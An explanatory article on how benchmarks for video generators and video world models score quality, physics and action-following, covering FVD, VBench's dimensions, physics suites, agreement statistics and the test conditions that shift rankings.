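# How benchmarks for video generators and video world models test physics, action-following and quality

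## What a video benchmark is made of

A video benchmark is a standard test for software that makes video. Researchers give several models (programs that have learned from large collections of footage) the same tasks, score the videos and compare the scores. Older tests mostly measured how closely the output resembled real footage. After developers began to promote these models as simulators of the physical world, tests widened to cover whether a video fits its prompt, whether its events could happen, and whether it shows the result of a robot's or a player's commands. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace that shift across the field in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*.

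### Generators and world models

This section uses one example scene throughout, in which a robot arm pushes a cup off a table.

A text-to-video generator makes a video from a written prompt, sometimes with a first image. Given the words "a robot arm pushes a cup off a table", it invents the arm, the cup, the room and the light, so thousands of quite different videos would be correct. A video world model predicts the future frames of a scene, usually from the current frame and an instruction or action. In this case the cup and the table already exist, and the model has to predict what happens to them. According to Wu and colleagues, a general generator aims to produce plausible content, while a world model learns how the state of a scene evolves.

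The difference between video generators and video world models lies more in the task than in the program. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, gave generators such as Sora and Runway Gen 3 a frame from a filmed experiment and had them produce the next five seconds, which is a world model's task.

A model's conditioning is the input it receives at the start, and it determines how much the model is free to invent. Text alone specifies the event and leaves the rest open. A first image also specifies which cup, which table and how close the cup is to the edge. Action conditioning adds explicit control signals, in this case the arm's joint commands, so the video can also be wrong by failing to follow them. If the commands stop the gripper two centimetres short of the cup, the cup should stay where it is, and a video in which it falls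 is wrong even if it looks good. Wu and colleagues distinguish world models that take no actions, those that receive the whole command sequence in advance, and interactive ones, which accept new commands while the video is still being generated.

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) notes that recent quality and physics benchmarks target text-to-video generation and leave out action-conditioned simulation. A usable world model also has to remember an object, such as a cup, while an arm hides it, and respond correctly when someone intervenes. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) contrasts these requirements with the older practice of grading short clips for realism. For a robotics team, a model that stands in for real trials of a robot's control program is useful to the extent that it predicts how often the program succeeds,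 according to *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). A high score on a generator benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model meets any of these requirements.

### The four parts

Every benchmark starts from test inputs, which include prompts, first images, commands and sometimes recordings of real events. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) compare a good input to an exam question. A person who reads the prompt and sees the first frame should be able to predict the outcome, but the wording must not reveal it. "The arm pushes the cup" fails this standard if the cup would stay on the table after a gentle push but fall after a hard one, because the reader can't tell which will happen.

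The next part of a benchmark is the set of generated videos. Most models involve some randomness, so the same input yields a different clip each time, and one clip per input is weak evidence of what a model can do. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models four times on each of 40 tasks, for a total of 1,280 videos.

The third part is the scorer, which turns a video or set of videos into a number. The fourth is a check of the scorer against people, who rate or compare some of the same videos. Without this check, a reader can't tell whether people watching the videos would agree with the scores. In *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a suite for text-to-video generators, annotators compared four models in all six possible pairings.

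Scorers come in two kinds. Reference-based scorers compare the generated video with real or simulated footage, and reference-free scorers do without.

### Scoring against a reference

The best-known reference-based scorer is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues introduced in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018). A recent survey, *World Models* (2026), calls it the de facto standard. FVD measures how far apart a set of real videos and a set of generated ones are, without pairing each generated video with a real one.

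The calculation begins with I3D, a neural network that learned to recognise human actions from YouTube clips. Each video goes through I3D, and the network's final layer gives a list of numbers that summarises the clip. For each pile one then computes the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With r for real and g for generated:

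$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each video gives only one number, the formula simplifies to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The first term grows when the generated videos differ from the real ones on average, and the second grows when they vary too little or too much, so a lower score is better. A model that generated the same flawless video of a falling cup every time could match the average but would still be penalized for its lack of variation.

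In practice, even two sets of videos drawn from the same real footage have an FVD above zero, because a finite sample gives only a noisy estimate of μ and Σ. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore insist on equal sample sizes when comparing models. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that FVD also shifts with details as minor as image compression settings, so numbers from two papers may not be comparable.

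Unterthiner and colleagues did the original check of FVD against human judgment, using models trained on footage of a robot arm pushing objects around. They picked ten models that ranged from good to bad by FVD and showed raters pairs of clips. Raters preferred the clip from the model with the better FVD in 71.9% of comparisons. They agreed with one another in 83.3%, so FVD came fairly close to the practical ceiling. But when two models differed by fewer than 50 points, agreement between FVD and the raters was close to chance. The clips were 16 frames long and came from 2018 models, so the 50-point threshold may not apply to current ones, but a lead of a few points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

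Later work found that FVD responds more to the quality of individual frames than to motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) distorted real videos in two ways. In one set every frame had the same warp or blur, and in the other the distortion changed from frame to frame, so that the picture wobbled badly. Individual frames were about equally poor in both sets. FVD was only 3.6% higher for the wobbling set on a dataset of faces, and 14% to 36% higher on the five other datasets. Choosing carefully among completely frozen videos also lowered FVD a good deal without adding any motion. The team traced much of the fault to I3D, which can often recognise an action from the objects in view. Features from a network trained without action labels were far more sensitive to the wobble. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* reports that FVD also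 essentially fails to detect content that repeats unrealistically over longer stretches.

A worse problem for world models is that FVD ignores which input produced which video. Better features do not fix this. Suppose half the commands push the cup left and half push it right, and the model does the opposite every time. Its videos contain the same mix of lefts and rights as a perfect model's, so its FVD can be just as good. Wu and colleagues similarly note that, for text prompts, a distance between whole sets of videos cannot detect videos that have swapped prompts.

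The remedy is to compare each generated video with one recording of what the real cup did from the same first frame. This catches the left-right swap. However, Motamed and colleagues point out that the oldest measures of this type, such as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is based on pixel differences), are not sensitive to whether the motion is correct. Because the cup is small, a video in which it never moves will match the recording in nearly every pixel. Motamed and colleagues instead compare where, when and how much movement occurs, along with a pixel measure. Any comparison with a single recording can also be too harsh. The real cup may have landed on its side when it could as easily have landed upright, and Wu and colleagues warn that frame-by-frame measures penalise valid alternative futures. For this reason, Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice and use the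 difference between the two takes to set the level they count as 100%.

### Scoring without a reference

Reference-free scorers fall into three groups. Feature similarity takes the least computation. A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the scorer measures how similar the lists are from one frame to the next, or how well they match the words of the prompt. If the cup changes colour halfway down, the similarity drops. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a completely static video can score well on consistency, so they added a separate measure of motion.

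A judge model is a vision-language model, which takes images or video as input and answers in text. The scorer shows it the clip and asks a question such as "Does the cup fall after the arm touches it?" Judges can handle almost any scene, but they fail to recognise some physical errors. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics.

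Physical measurement replaces the question with a calculation. Software tracks the cup, and the scorer tests whether its path satisfies a stated relation. If that relation is a well-chosen ratio, the scorer doesn't need the camera's distance or the true frame rate. For example, an object falling from rest covers four times the distance in twice the time, whatever the units, so the scorer can use pixels and frame counts. Similarly, a projectile launched at 45° that lands at its starting height should reach a peak height of a quarter of its range, and Gao and colleagues use that ratio as one of their tests. Measurement misses whatever the chosen relation leaves out, so a cup that falls correctly would pass even if the arm never touched it.

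### Agreement with people

Suppose a metric and a group of people each rank four models, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Rank by the metric | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that a metric and people put in the same order. Four models make six pairs. Here the metric and people agree on A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C, and disagree on B–D and C–D, so agreement is 4/6, or 67%. Coin flips would give 50% on average.

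Rank correlation expresses the same comparison on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). Kendall's tau subtracts the disagreeing pairs from the agreeing ones and divides by the total: (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Spearman's rho uses the gaps between the ranks, which here are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 6, and for n models

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{60} = 0.4$$

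One badly misplaced model, D, caused the entire drop in correlation. A high correlation can also arise by chance when there are few models, which should worry benchmark users more. Four models have only 24 possible orders, and four of those give a rho of 0.8 or higher, so a scorer that ranked at random would score that high one time in six. A high correlation over four models, the number in VBench's original check, is weak evidence by itself.

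The same statistics can compare two versions of a benchmark. Rädsch and colleagues repaired the prompts, recordings and scoring formula of the test built by Motamed and colleagues. The old and new rankings of six models correlated at a rho of 0.65 and a tau of 0.46, which means four of the fifteen pairs of models switched order.

Pairwise agreement is lower on single videos than on model averages because one clip is a noisy sample, and it also depends on how ties are treated. Gao and colleagues compared videos within each task and counted a match only when scorer and annotator chose the same order or both called a tie. Their scorer reached 51.6%, but two human annotators reached only 56.6% under the same rule, so a scorer's agreement rate is hard to interpret without the human rate.

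### Three meanings of "physics"

Many suites report a physics score, but "physics" can refer to three different checks. The loosest is whether the video looks possible to a person or a judge model. A stricter one is whether the video matches a recording of what happened. The third is whether quantities measured in the video obey a stated law.

The cup shows how easily these can disagree. If it drops at a steady speed instead of speeding up, it fails a law test and loses some points for timing in a comparison with the recording, but a casual viewer may not notice. If it falls properly and lands upright where the filmed cup tipped over, it loses points only in the comparison with the recording. If it follows a perfect arc and then sinks through the floor, a law test that covers only the fall gives the video full marks, though the error would be obvious even to a child.

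## Choosing a benchmark and fixing the test conditions

A model can run a benchmark only if it accepts the benchmark's inputs, so input type is the first thing to check. Fourteen of the main suites fall into four groups by input.

Five of the benchmarks need only a text prompt. VBench and its successor VBench-2.0 cover general quality, while PhyGenBench, VideoPhy-2 and PhyWorldBench (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focus on physics.

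Four of the benchmarks supply a first frame as well as text: WorldModelBench, Physics-IQ (the filmed experiments of Motamed and colleagues), World Models' Last Exam in Physics by Gao and colleagues, and *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), which converts generated videos into robot actions and runs those actions in a simulator.

Two benchmarks give the model a short clip. Physion++ has the model predict whether two objects will touch, and *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has it continue the clip.

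The other three benchmarks accept several kinds of control. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) test models that take text, camera paths or key presses. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models of a two-armed robot, some of which take joint commands.

In the table's physics column, "judged" means scored by opinion, "matched" means compared with a known outcome, and "measured" means calculated from the video.

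| Suite | Date | Input the model must accept | Test cases | Physics check | Action check | Reference needed | Human validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench | 2023 | Text | 946 | None | None | No | Preferences among four models |
| VBench-2.0 | 2025 | Text | – | Judged | None | No | Human annotations |
| PhyGenBench | 2024 | Text | 160 | Judged | None | No | Human ratings |
| VideoPhy-2 | 2025 | Text | – | Judged | None | No | Human ratings |
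| PhyWorldBench | July 2025 | Text | 1,050 | Judged | None | No | Human yes/no ratings |
| WorldModelBench | Feb 2025 | First frame and text | 350 | Judged | Text instructions only | No | Human labels, trained judge |
| Physics-IQ | 2025 | First frame and text | 198, each filmed twice | Matched | None | Yes | Second take sets the 100% level |
| Last Exam | Oct 2026 | First frame and text | 40 | Measured | None | No | 320 rated videos |
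| RoboWM-Bench | Apr 2026 | First frame and text | 16 tasks, 10 layouts each | Actions must work in a simulator | Actions recovered from the video | No | Replay of real robot runs |
| Physion++ | 2023 | Short clip | – | Matched | None | Simulated outcome | People answer the same questions |
| WorldBench | Jan 2026 | Short clip | 469 + 279 | Matched; measured | None | Yes for the 469 | 50 raters, r = 0.66 to 0.85 |
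| WBench | May 2026 | First frame, with text, camera path or keys | 289 (158 without text control) | Judged | Camera path measured, other actions judged | No | 400 raters, rho ≥ 0.94 over 4–6 models |
| WorldExam | Aug 2026 | First frame, with text, camera path or keys | 1,474 | Judged | Camera and subject paths measured | No | 800 cases, rho = 0.86 |
| WorldArena | Feb 2026 | First frame, with text or robot commands | 500 | Judged; arm's path matched | Instruction following judged | For some metrics | 70 raters, r = 0.83 |

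The counts for VBench and WorldModelBench come from Ying and colleagues, and those for PhyGenBench and Physics-IQ come from Gu and colleagues. A dash means that neither team's main comparison table includes the suite.

### What the published comparison tables get wrong

Papers that introduce a benchmark suite usually include a table of ticks and crosses comparing it with rival suites. In the tables by Shang et al., Ying et al. and Yang et al., the new suite is the only one with a tick in every column. Each team chose its own columns, so a full row of ticks is weak evidence that its suite is better.

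The ticks also conflict. WorldScore is a suite for generated scenes that the viewer explores with a camera. Shang and colleagues mark it as measuring consistency, but Ying and colleagues mark it as not doing so. Both teams mark WorldModelBench as lacking a visual quality score, but *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists frame-by-frame and temporal quality among the benchmark's outputs.

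A benchmark can also have a tick for something it tests poorly. WorldArena has a tick for controllability, and one of the three metrics behind it is called Action Following. To compute it, Shang and colleagues give a model three different instructions for the same first frame and measure how much the three videos differ. A model that responds to every instruction with a different wrong movement would score well. In their results, the text-driven version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 has the highest Action Following score of 14 models but the second-lowest score for following instructions. CtrlWorld, whose arm movements are closest to the real recordings, ranks near the bottom on Action Following.

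The table in PhyWorldBench compares benchmark sizes, but its units differ from row to row. Gu and colleagues list 1,050 prompts for their own suite, 160 for PhyGenBench and 396 for Physics-IQ. Their 1,050 prompts are 350 scenarios in three wordings each, and the 396 are filmed clips, including both takes of every experiment. The table also omits VideoPhy-2, which the paper cites elsewhere.

The number of clips to generate is a better guide to the work. Testing one model takes 160 clips on the Last Exam and 1,050 on PhyWorldBench. All of WBench takes 1,058, since each of its 289 cases has several turns. VBench takes more than 4,700 because it uses five clips per prompt.

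### Matching a suite to a model

A generator that accepts only text can run the five text suites. It can't run Physics-IQ, WorldBench, WorldArena, RoboWM-Bench, WBench, WorldExam or Physion++, because each begins with a particular scene that the model can't receive. A recording of one cup can't be used to grade a video of a different cup.

It is less clear whether The Last Exam suits text-only models. Its calculations need no recording, so in principle they would work on any clip of a pendulum. But Gao and colleagues built each first frame so that the pivots, angles and liquid levels were clearly visible, and a text-only model might well show the pendulum from a viewpoint that ruins the measurement. WorldModelBench also pairs its text with an image. A text-only model could use the text alone, but its scores should not be ranked with those of models that saw the image.

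VBench plus one of the physics suites is a reasonable choice for such a generator. Neither VBench nor VBench-2.0 tests whether a scene stays the same while the camera points elsewhere, according to the comparison in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026).

An image-to-video model has far more options. It can run the Last Exam, Physics-IQ and WorldModelBench, all 289 cases of WBench if it takes text, and most or all of WorldExam. PhyGenBench, VideoPhy-2 and PhyWorldBench supply no first image. A tester could make one with an image generator, but the score would then depend on the image generator too. WorldBench supplies a clip, which helps because a still picture of a ball in the air doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. Upadhyay and colleagues also test image-to-video models on it, but a model that starts from one frame has less information about the motion.

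For physics alone, the Last Exam is the cheapest of these to run. Physics-IQ suits someone who needs to check whether the outcome matches a real event, and the version repaired by Rädsch and colleagues is the better one to use. *AxE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer alternative with 1,103 recordings, mostly of people handling everyday objects. The paper also adds 884 altered cases to WBench, so a report on WBench should state whether it includes them.

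RoboWM-Bench is worth the effort only if the videos will guide a robot. Even then, the tester has to choose between its human-hand and robot-arm tests, because their scores differ so much. Wan 2.6, a general video generator, completed the "put in drawer" task in 80% of trials when the video showed a human hand and in none when it showed a robot arm.

The controls a model accepts also determine which parts of a suite it can run. Models that accept only camera paths or key presses can run 158 of WBench's 289 cases. In WorldExam, camera-driven models can attempt two of the eight tasks, and only two of the seven key-driven models could control a visible character well enough to enter the interaction tests. Yang and colleagues sensibly report the interaction tasks separately from the other two, but the interaction averages still cover different tasks for different models. Text-driven models are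 averaged over six tasks and key-driven models over five, because the task of reaching a stated goal needs language. Without that task, Veo 3.1's average falls from 65.0 to 61.0.

Of the fourteen suites, only WorldArena suits a robot model that takes joint commands. The key presses in WBench and WorldExam move a camera or a character, so they can't express "rotate the elbow by ten degrees". RoboWM-Bench gives the model a written task and works out the arm's actions from the video, so it can't test a model that needs those actions as input. Physics-IQ, WorldBench and the Last Exam supply no commands.

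Even WorldArena only partly fits such a model. Shang and colleagues score the model's videos and can test robot control programs inside it, but they ran their other two robot tests on models that don't take joint commands. Where training code was available, they also fine-tuned the models on footage from the same simulated robot, so an untuned model starts at a disadvantage. According to *Dual Exam* (2026), *WorldArena 2.0* adds touch prediction and real-robot settings, so a score should include the version number. None of the fourteen directly tests whether a video shows the result of a particular joint command. A team that needs to know this should compare the generated arm's movement with a recording of an arm carrying out the same command.

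### Prompts and first frames

Some commercial services use a language model to rewrite prompts before the video model receives them. Suppose a benchmark tests whether the video model can predict what happens after "the arm pushes the cup". If the language model adds "the cup tips over the edge and falls", the video model only has to render the outcome described in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues left this rewriting on, treating it as part of the product, and they acknowledge that it may help a model plan how a scene unfolds. In their object test, which leaves the expected reaction out of the prompt, Veo 3.1 scored 76 and the best key-driven model scored 34. The rewriting may account for some of that gap.

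People choosing a product should probably test it with prompt rewriting on. To compare video models, testers should turn rewriting off or, if the service has no way to do that, give every model the same expanded prompt. They should report which setup they used.

Even without a rewriter, the wording of a prompt changes what the test measures. Gu and colleagues wrote each scenario as a short event, as an event with its physical consequences, and as a detailed narrative. The version with consequences tests instruction-following more than physics prediction, so an average over all three mixes the two abilities.

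The first frame also needs care. Gao and colleagues generated first frames with an image model, made trial videos from them, and revised any frame that left the set-up unclear. They then gave all eight video models the same frames. Yang and colleagues discarded images that already showed the event or hid an important object.

Two models may still receive different versions of the same picture. Yang and colleagues crop each picture around its centre to fit the model, at sizes from 560 × 336 to 1280 × 720 pixels, including 1024 × 768 for one model. Cropping a wide picture to 1024 × 768 cuts off its sides, which may remove an object near the edge, such as a cup. A tester should save the cropped frames and check them for missing objects.

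In tests with several turns, Ying and colleagues start each new turn of a text-driven model from the last frame of its previous clip, so a mistake in the first turn becomes part of the input to the second. Across the models they tested, navigation scores were 33 points lower from the fourth turn on than in the first. A single average over all turns therefore depends heavily on how many turns the test has.

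### Length, resolution and distance

Length can reverse a ranking. Upadhyay and colleagues score part of WorldBench by how well the objects in a generated video overlap with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages for two models in NVIDIA's Cosmos family:

| Model | Frames | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1, 7 billion parameters | 33 | 0.45 |
| Cosmos-1, 7 billion parameters | 121 | 0.26 |
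| Cosmos-1 autoregressive, 5 billion parameters | 33 | 0.42 |

The larger model is slightly ahead of the smaller one when their videos are the same length, but looks much worse at its full length of 121 frames. This is probably because errors build up. A ball that starts slightly too slow is a little behind after one second and well behind after four, and the average includes every frame, so the later errors make a longer video's result worse.

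Most suites still let each model use its own settings. In the Last Exam, clips range from 81 to 129 frames and from 832 × 464 to 1344 × 768 pixels. Yang and colleagues also keep the defaults, except that they limit models that can generate indefinitely to between 100 and 200 frames. This shows each model at its best, which is fair to the developers, but the scores then reflect both the model's ability and the difficulty of its test. Where clips differ in length, also scoring an opening stretch of the same length from each would separate the two.

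The distance the camera travels has a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues doubled the usual distance for one model, NeoVerse, its average visual quality score fell from 77.5 to 75.1. At a tenth of the usual distance, the score rose to 80.4, because the model had little new scenery to generate.

They correct for this by first generating a trial clip and measuring how many pixels, *d*, a marked object shifts sideways. They then multiply the requested movement by

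$$k = \frac{W}{2d}$$

where *W* is the width of the frame. If the object shifted by a quarter of the frame, *k* is 2, and the final clip asks for twice the movement. The aim is for the object to cross half the frame in every model's video. They apply the correction only to camera-driven models, so comparisons with the other kinds are still uneven.

### Seeds, samples and refusals

A seed is the number that fixes a model's random choices, so the same seed and settings should give the same clip. Gao and colleagues generate four clips per task, with seeds 42 to 45 where the model allows it, and VBench's published protocol uses five clips per prompt. Fixing the seeds makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't make two models comparable, because seed 42 leads to different random choices in each.

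More samples make a comparison more reliable. Scores in the Last Exam run from 0 to 100, so the standard deviation within a task can't exceed 50. With 160 clips per model, the standard error of a model's average is at most 50/√160, or about 4 points. The top two models, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, are 2.9 points apart, which is a reason not to treat their order as settled. The real error is probably smaller than 4 points, and the four clips per task are enough to estimate it.

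RoboWM-Bench uses ten starting layouts per task, so each success adds ten percentage points to a model's score. On placing an object on a plate with a robot arm, Wan 2.6 scores 20% and Veo 3.1 scores 10%, a difference of one trial. With samples this small, a tester who picks the best of several clips can produce almost any ranking, so the tester should count every clip and say so when reporting the results.

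Closed models sometimes refuse prompts, and the score depends on how refusals are counted. If a model refuses 10 of 100 prompts and averages 60 on the rest, it scores 60 if refusals are dropped and 54 if they count as zeros. Both methods are valid, but dropping refusals can raise the score of a model that refuses hard prompts, and a model that refuses scenes with people isn't tested on them. The best practice is to publish the number of refusals and both averages.

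Missing videos can be hard to spot. In WorldExam's test of returning to a starting viewpoint, 19 of the 20 models have success rates that are multiples of 0.005, as 200 cases would give. Veo 3.1's rate is 0.447, which is impossible with 200 cases. This suggests that its average covers fewer videos, possibly because of refusals.

### The judge and other scoring software

Changing the judge model changes the scores. A name such as "GPT" is not enough to identify the judge, because a company can replace the model behind it. Ying and colleagues give the full version name, doubao-seed-2-0-lite-260215, which includes a date stamp. Xu and colleagues report that they run their judge at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

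The judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. Gu and colleagues measured how well several judges separated videos that people had passed on physics from videos they had failed, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect judge scores 100. Four judges with an ordinary prompt scored between 59.8 and 61.6. One of them, GPT-o1, scored 75.1 when told in the prompt that the video was AI-generated and asked to describe it before answering. Published results should therefore include the full prompt. A judge that scores 75.1 still makes many errors, so people should rate the videos if two generators have close scores on PhyWorldBench.

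The number of frames the judge sees also matters. Yang and colleagues show their judge ten frames from each clip, regardless of its length. For a 192-frame video, that is about one frame in 19, so the judge could miss a quick touch between the arm and the cup.

Scores from measurement software can be as unstable as scores from software that judges videos. Yang and colleagues recovered camera paths with one 3D reconstruction program, then repeated the scoring with another. Overall scores in the camera tests changed by 3.1% on average, and the leading models stayed ahead. However, half of the overall score comes from visual quality, which the choice of program hardly affects. Veo 3.1's camera control score fell from 40.8 to 21.3 for the same videos.

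For this reason, copying another model's score from an older paper is risky. It is safer to keep the videos and score every model again with the same software.

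## Scoring how a video looks without a reference video

VBench splits the quality of a generated video into 16 dimensions and scores each one with separate software. Seven dimensions cover how the video looks regardless of the prompt, and the other nine cover whether it matches the prompt. Huang and colleagues wrote about 100 prompts for each dimension. Some dimensions share a set of prompts, so the suite has 946 in total.

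### How VBench computes its scores

Subject consistency measures whether a thing such as the cup keeps its appearance. A neural network called DINO turns each frame into a list of numbers. Huang and colleagues chose it because its output differs even between two objects of the same kind, such as two cups. The scorer compares each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it:

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\langle d_1, d_t\rangle + \langle d_{t-1}, d_t\rangle}{2}$$

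*T* is the number of frames, *d* is a frame's list of numbers, and the brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. Suppose that in a three-frame clip, frame 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to frame 1, and frame 3 has a similarity of 0.8 to frame 1 and 0.9 to frame 2. Averaging each frame's similarities to the first and previous frames gives 0.90 for frame 2 and 0.85 for frame 3, so the clip's score is their average, 0.875. Comparing with the first frame detects a cup that changes slowly, while comparing with the previous frame detects a sudden change.

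Background consistency uses the same formula with CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. In *WorldJen*, a rival benchmark, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) point out that VBench shrinks frames to 224 × 224 pixels before either network processes them. A cup 60 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel frame would then be about 10 pixels wide, so a change in its handle could easily disappear.

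Temporal flickering is the average difference in pixel values between consecutive frames, on a scale from 0 to 255. Movement changes pixels too, so testers prompt for still scenes and the software discards clips that move. To get enough still clips, testers generate 25 per prompt for this dimension instead of the usual five, which brings a full run to 6,230 videos by Inbasekar and colleagues' count. The score is (255 − difference)/255, so a visible average flicker of 5 levels still earns 98%.

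To score motion smoothness, the software deletes every second frame, has another network fill the gaps, and measures how much the filled-in frames differ from the deleted ones. The network assumes that things move along simple paths over a few frames. Huang and colleagues describe this test as a check that motion follows physical law, but it is a weak one. Frames of a cup bouncing off the floor are harder to fill in than frames of a cup sinking steadily through it, because the bounce abruptly changes the cup's direction.

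Two further networks rate single frames, one for beauty and one for faults such as blur and overexposure.

The nine prompt dimensions mostly rely on recognition software. An object detector measures the share of frames that contain the requested object, or all the requested objects together. The same detector checks colours and the relative positions of objects. An action classifier looks at 16 frames, and the clip passes if the requested action is among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers. A captioning model checks the scene. Similarity scores from CLIP and a video version of it measure style and how well the clip matches the prompt overall. For "a robot arm pushes a cup off a table", these tools can confirm that a cup and a table are present, but none of them checks that the cup fell because the arm touched it.

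The total combines all 16. The software first rescales each raw score between a lowest and a highest reference value. For most dimensions, Huang and colleagues took the highest value from real stock footage and the lowest from random noise or spliced frames. It then averages the scores within each group. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generators, gives the final step:

$$\text{Total} = \frac{4 \times \text{Quality} + \text{Semantic}}{5}$$

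"Semantic" is the prompt group. How the video looks therefore counts four times as much as whether it shows what the user requested.

### Why a nearly still video scores well

If a generator returns a photograph of a cup repeated for five seconds, the video gets full marks on four of the seven quality dimensions. Because every frame is identical, both consistency scores are 100% and the flickering score is perfect. The interpolation network can also fill every gap exactly, so the motion smoothness score is perfect too.

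The original results show the same effect in real generators. These figures are history, since all four models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have long overtaken them, but they show the pattern clearly:

| Model | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 92.19% | 95.42% | 96.47% | 42.22% |
| LaVie | 91.41% | 97.47% | 96.38% | 49.72% |
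| ModelScope | 89.87% | 95.29% | 95.79% | 66.39% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.24% | 92.88% | 91.79% | 89.72% |

Dynamic degree is the share of a model's clips that contain clear movement. It rises from top to bottom, while subject consistency and motion smoothness fall at every step. Huang and colleagues suggest that LaVie's relatively static scenes helped its consistency scores. Large movements are also harder to generate well, so VideoCrafter's lower scores probably reflect a real weakness in part. The consistency scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

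Dynamic degree is meant to identify models that generate little movement. A program called RAFT estimates optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between frames. The scorer averages the largest 5% of these movements and uses the result to classify the clip as static or not. Using only the largest 5% makes the movement of small objects easier to detect, but the scorer can still miss it. If a cup fills 1% of the frame and moves 20 pixels while everything else is still, the average is only 4 pixels.

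This makes a frozen model easy to spot, but it only partly corrects the total. The published quality scores are consistent with dynamic degree having half the weight of each of the other six quality dimensions. A generator that returned frozen clips that looked as good as those of Google's Veo 3 would get full marks on four dimensions and zero for dynamic degree, for a quality score of about 82%. That is below Veo 3's own 85.70% but above LaVie's 78.78%.

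Two entries for Open-Sora 2.0 on Vchitect's *VBench Leaderboard*, which the team behind VBench maintains, show the trade-off between movement and consistency within one model. Their scores are identical on ten dimensions, which suggests that the developers regenerated only some of the clips. From one entry to the other, dynamic degree rose from 20.74% to 71.39%, subject consistency fell from 98.75% to 97.71%, and motion smoothness fell from 99.49% to 98.69%. The extra movement added 3.9 points to the quality score and the lost consistency removed 0.6, so for this model at least, moving more raised the total.

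Dynamic degree also doesn't measure whether the movement is correct. A clip can count as dynamic because the camera pans slowly over a motionless cup, or because a solid table wobbles. HiGen, an older model, has a dynamic degree of 99.17% but a flickering score of 93.24%, well below the usual 98% or 99%. And because each clip either passes or fails, one that barely passes counts as much as one full of action. To compare consistency fairly, a tester could compute it only over clips that pass as dynamic and report how many passed.

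### Which dimensions still separate models

The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 18 February 2026, so the latest generators are missing. IPOW leads with a total of 88.26%, followed by Vidu Q1 with 87.41%. Veo 3, in eighth place with 85.06%, is the only entry in the top ten for which the VBench team generated the clips itself. For the other nine, the model's developers supplied the clips and the VBench team only scored them.

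The table compares the range of scores among the top ten with LaVie's scores from 2023.

| Dimension | Top ten entries | LaVie (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Background consistency | 96.35–98.24% | 97.47% |
| Temporal flickering | 97.83–99.78% | 98.30% |
| Motion smoothness | 96.92–99.16% | 96.38% |
| Human action | 96.60–99.60% | 96.80% |
| Subject consistency | 91.86–97.36% | 91.41% |
| Imaging quality | 65.67–70.09% | 61.90% |
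| Dynamic degree | 72.43–99.72% | 49.72% |
| Multiple objects | 81.44–95.96% | 33.32% |
| Spatial relationship | 73.58–97.80% | 34.09% |
| Scene | 46.80–76.32% | 52.69% |

Scores for background consistency, flickering, motion smoothness and human action no longer distinguish strong models. LaVie's scores on three of the four fall within the current top ten's range. The December 2023 version of Runway's Gen-2 scores 99.58% on motion smoothness, higher than any model in the top ten, but only 18.89% on dynamic degree. The leaders' imaging quality scores are also close together, although they are far below 100%.

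Scores for multiple objects and spatial relationship still differ between models and show progress since 2023. Scene scores are harder to interpret, since LaVie beats one of the top ten models and the scores depend heavily on how much detail the prompt contains. In the VBench team's tests, Wan 2.2 scored 34.38% on scene with the original prompts and 56.80% with prompts expanded by a language model. LTX-2, a newer model that the team ran without expansion, has a total score of 79.35%, slightly below VideoCrafter 1.0's.

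*CodingVBench* (2026) found a similar split when it ran VBench on videos that language models made by writing web-page code and on clips from MiniMax H3, a current video generator. The motion and semantic dimensions were the ones that separated the coded videos from the generated ones.

Small differences in VBench's total score mean little. Wan 2.1's 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 84.26% with clips from its developers and 83.31% with clips from the VBench team. Its dynamic degree is 85.56% with the developers' clips and 65.19% with the VBench team's. The leaderboard can be filtered to show only models the VBench team ran itself, which is the better view for comparing products.

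### VBench scores and physics

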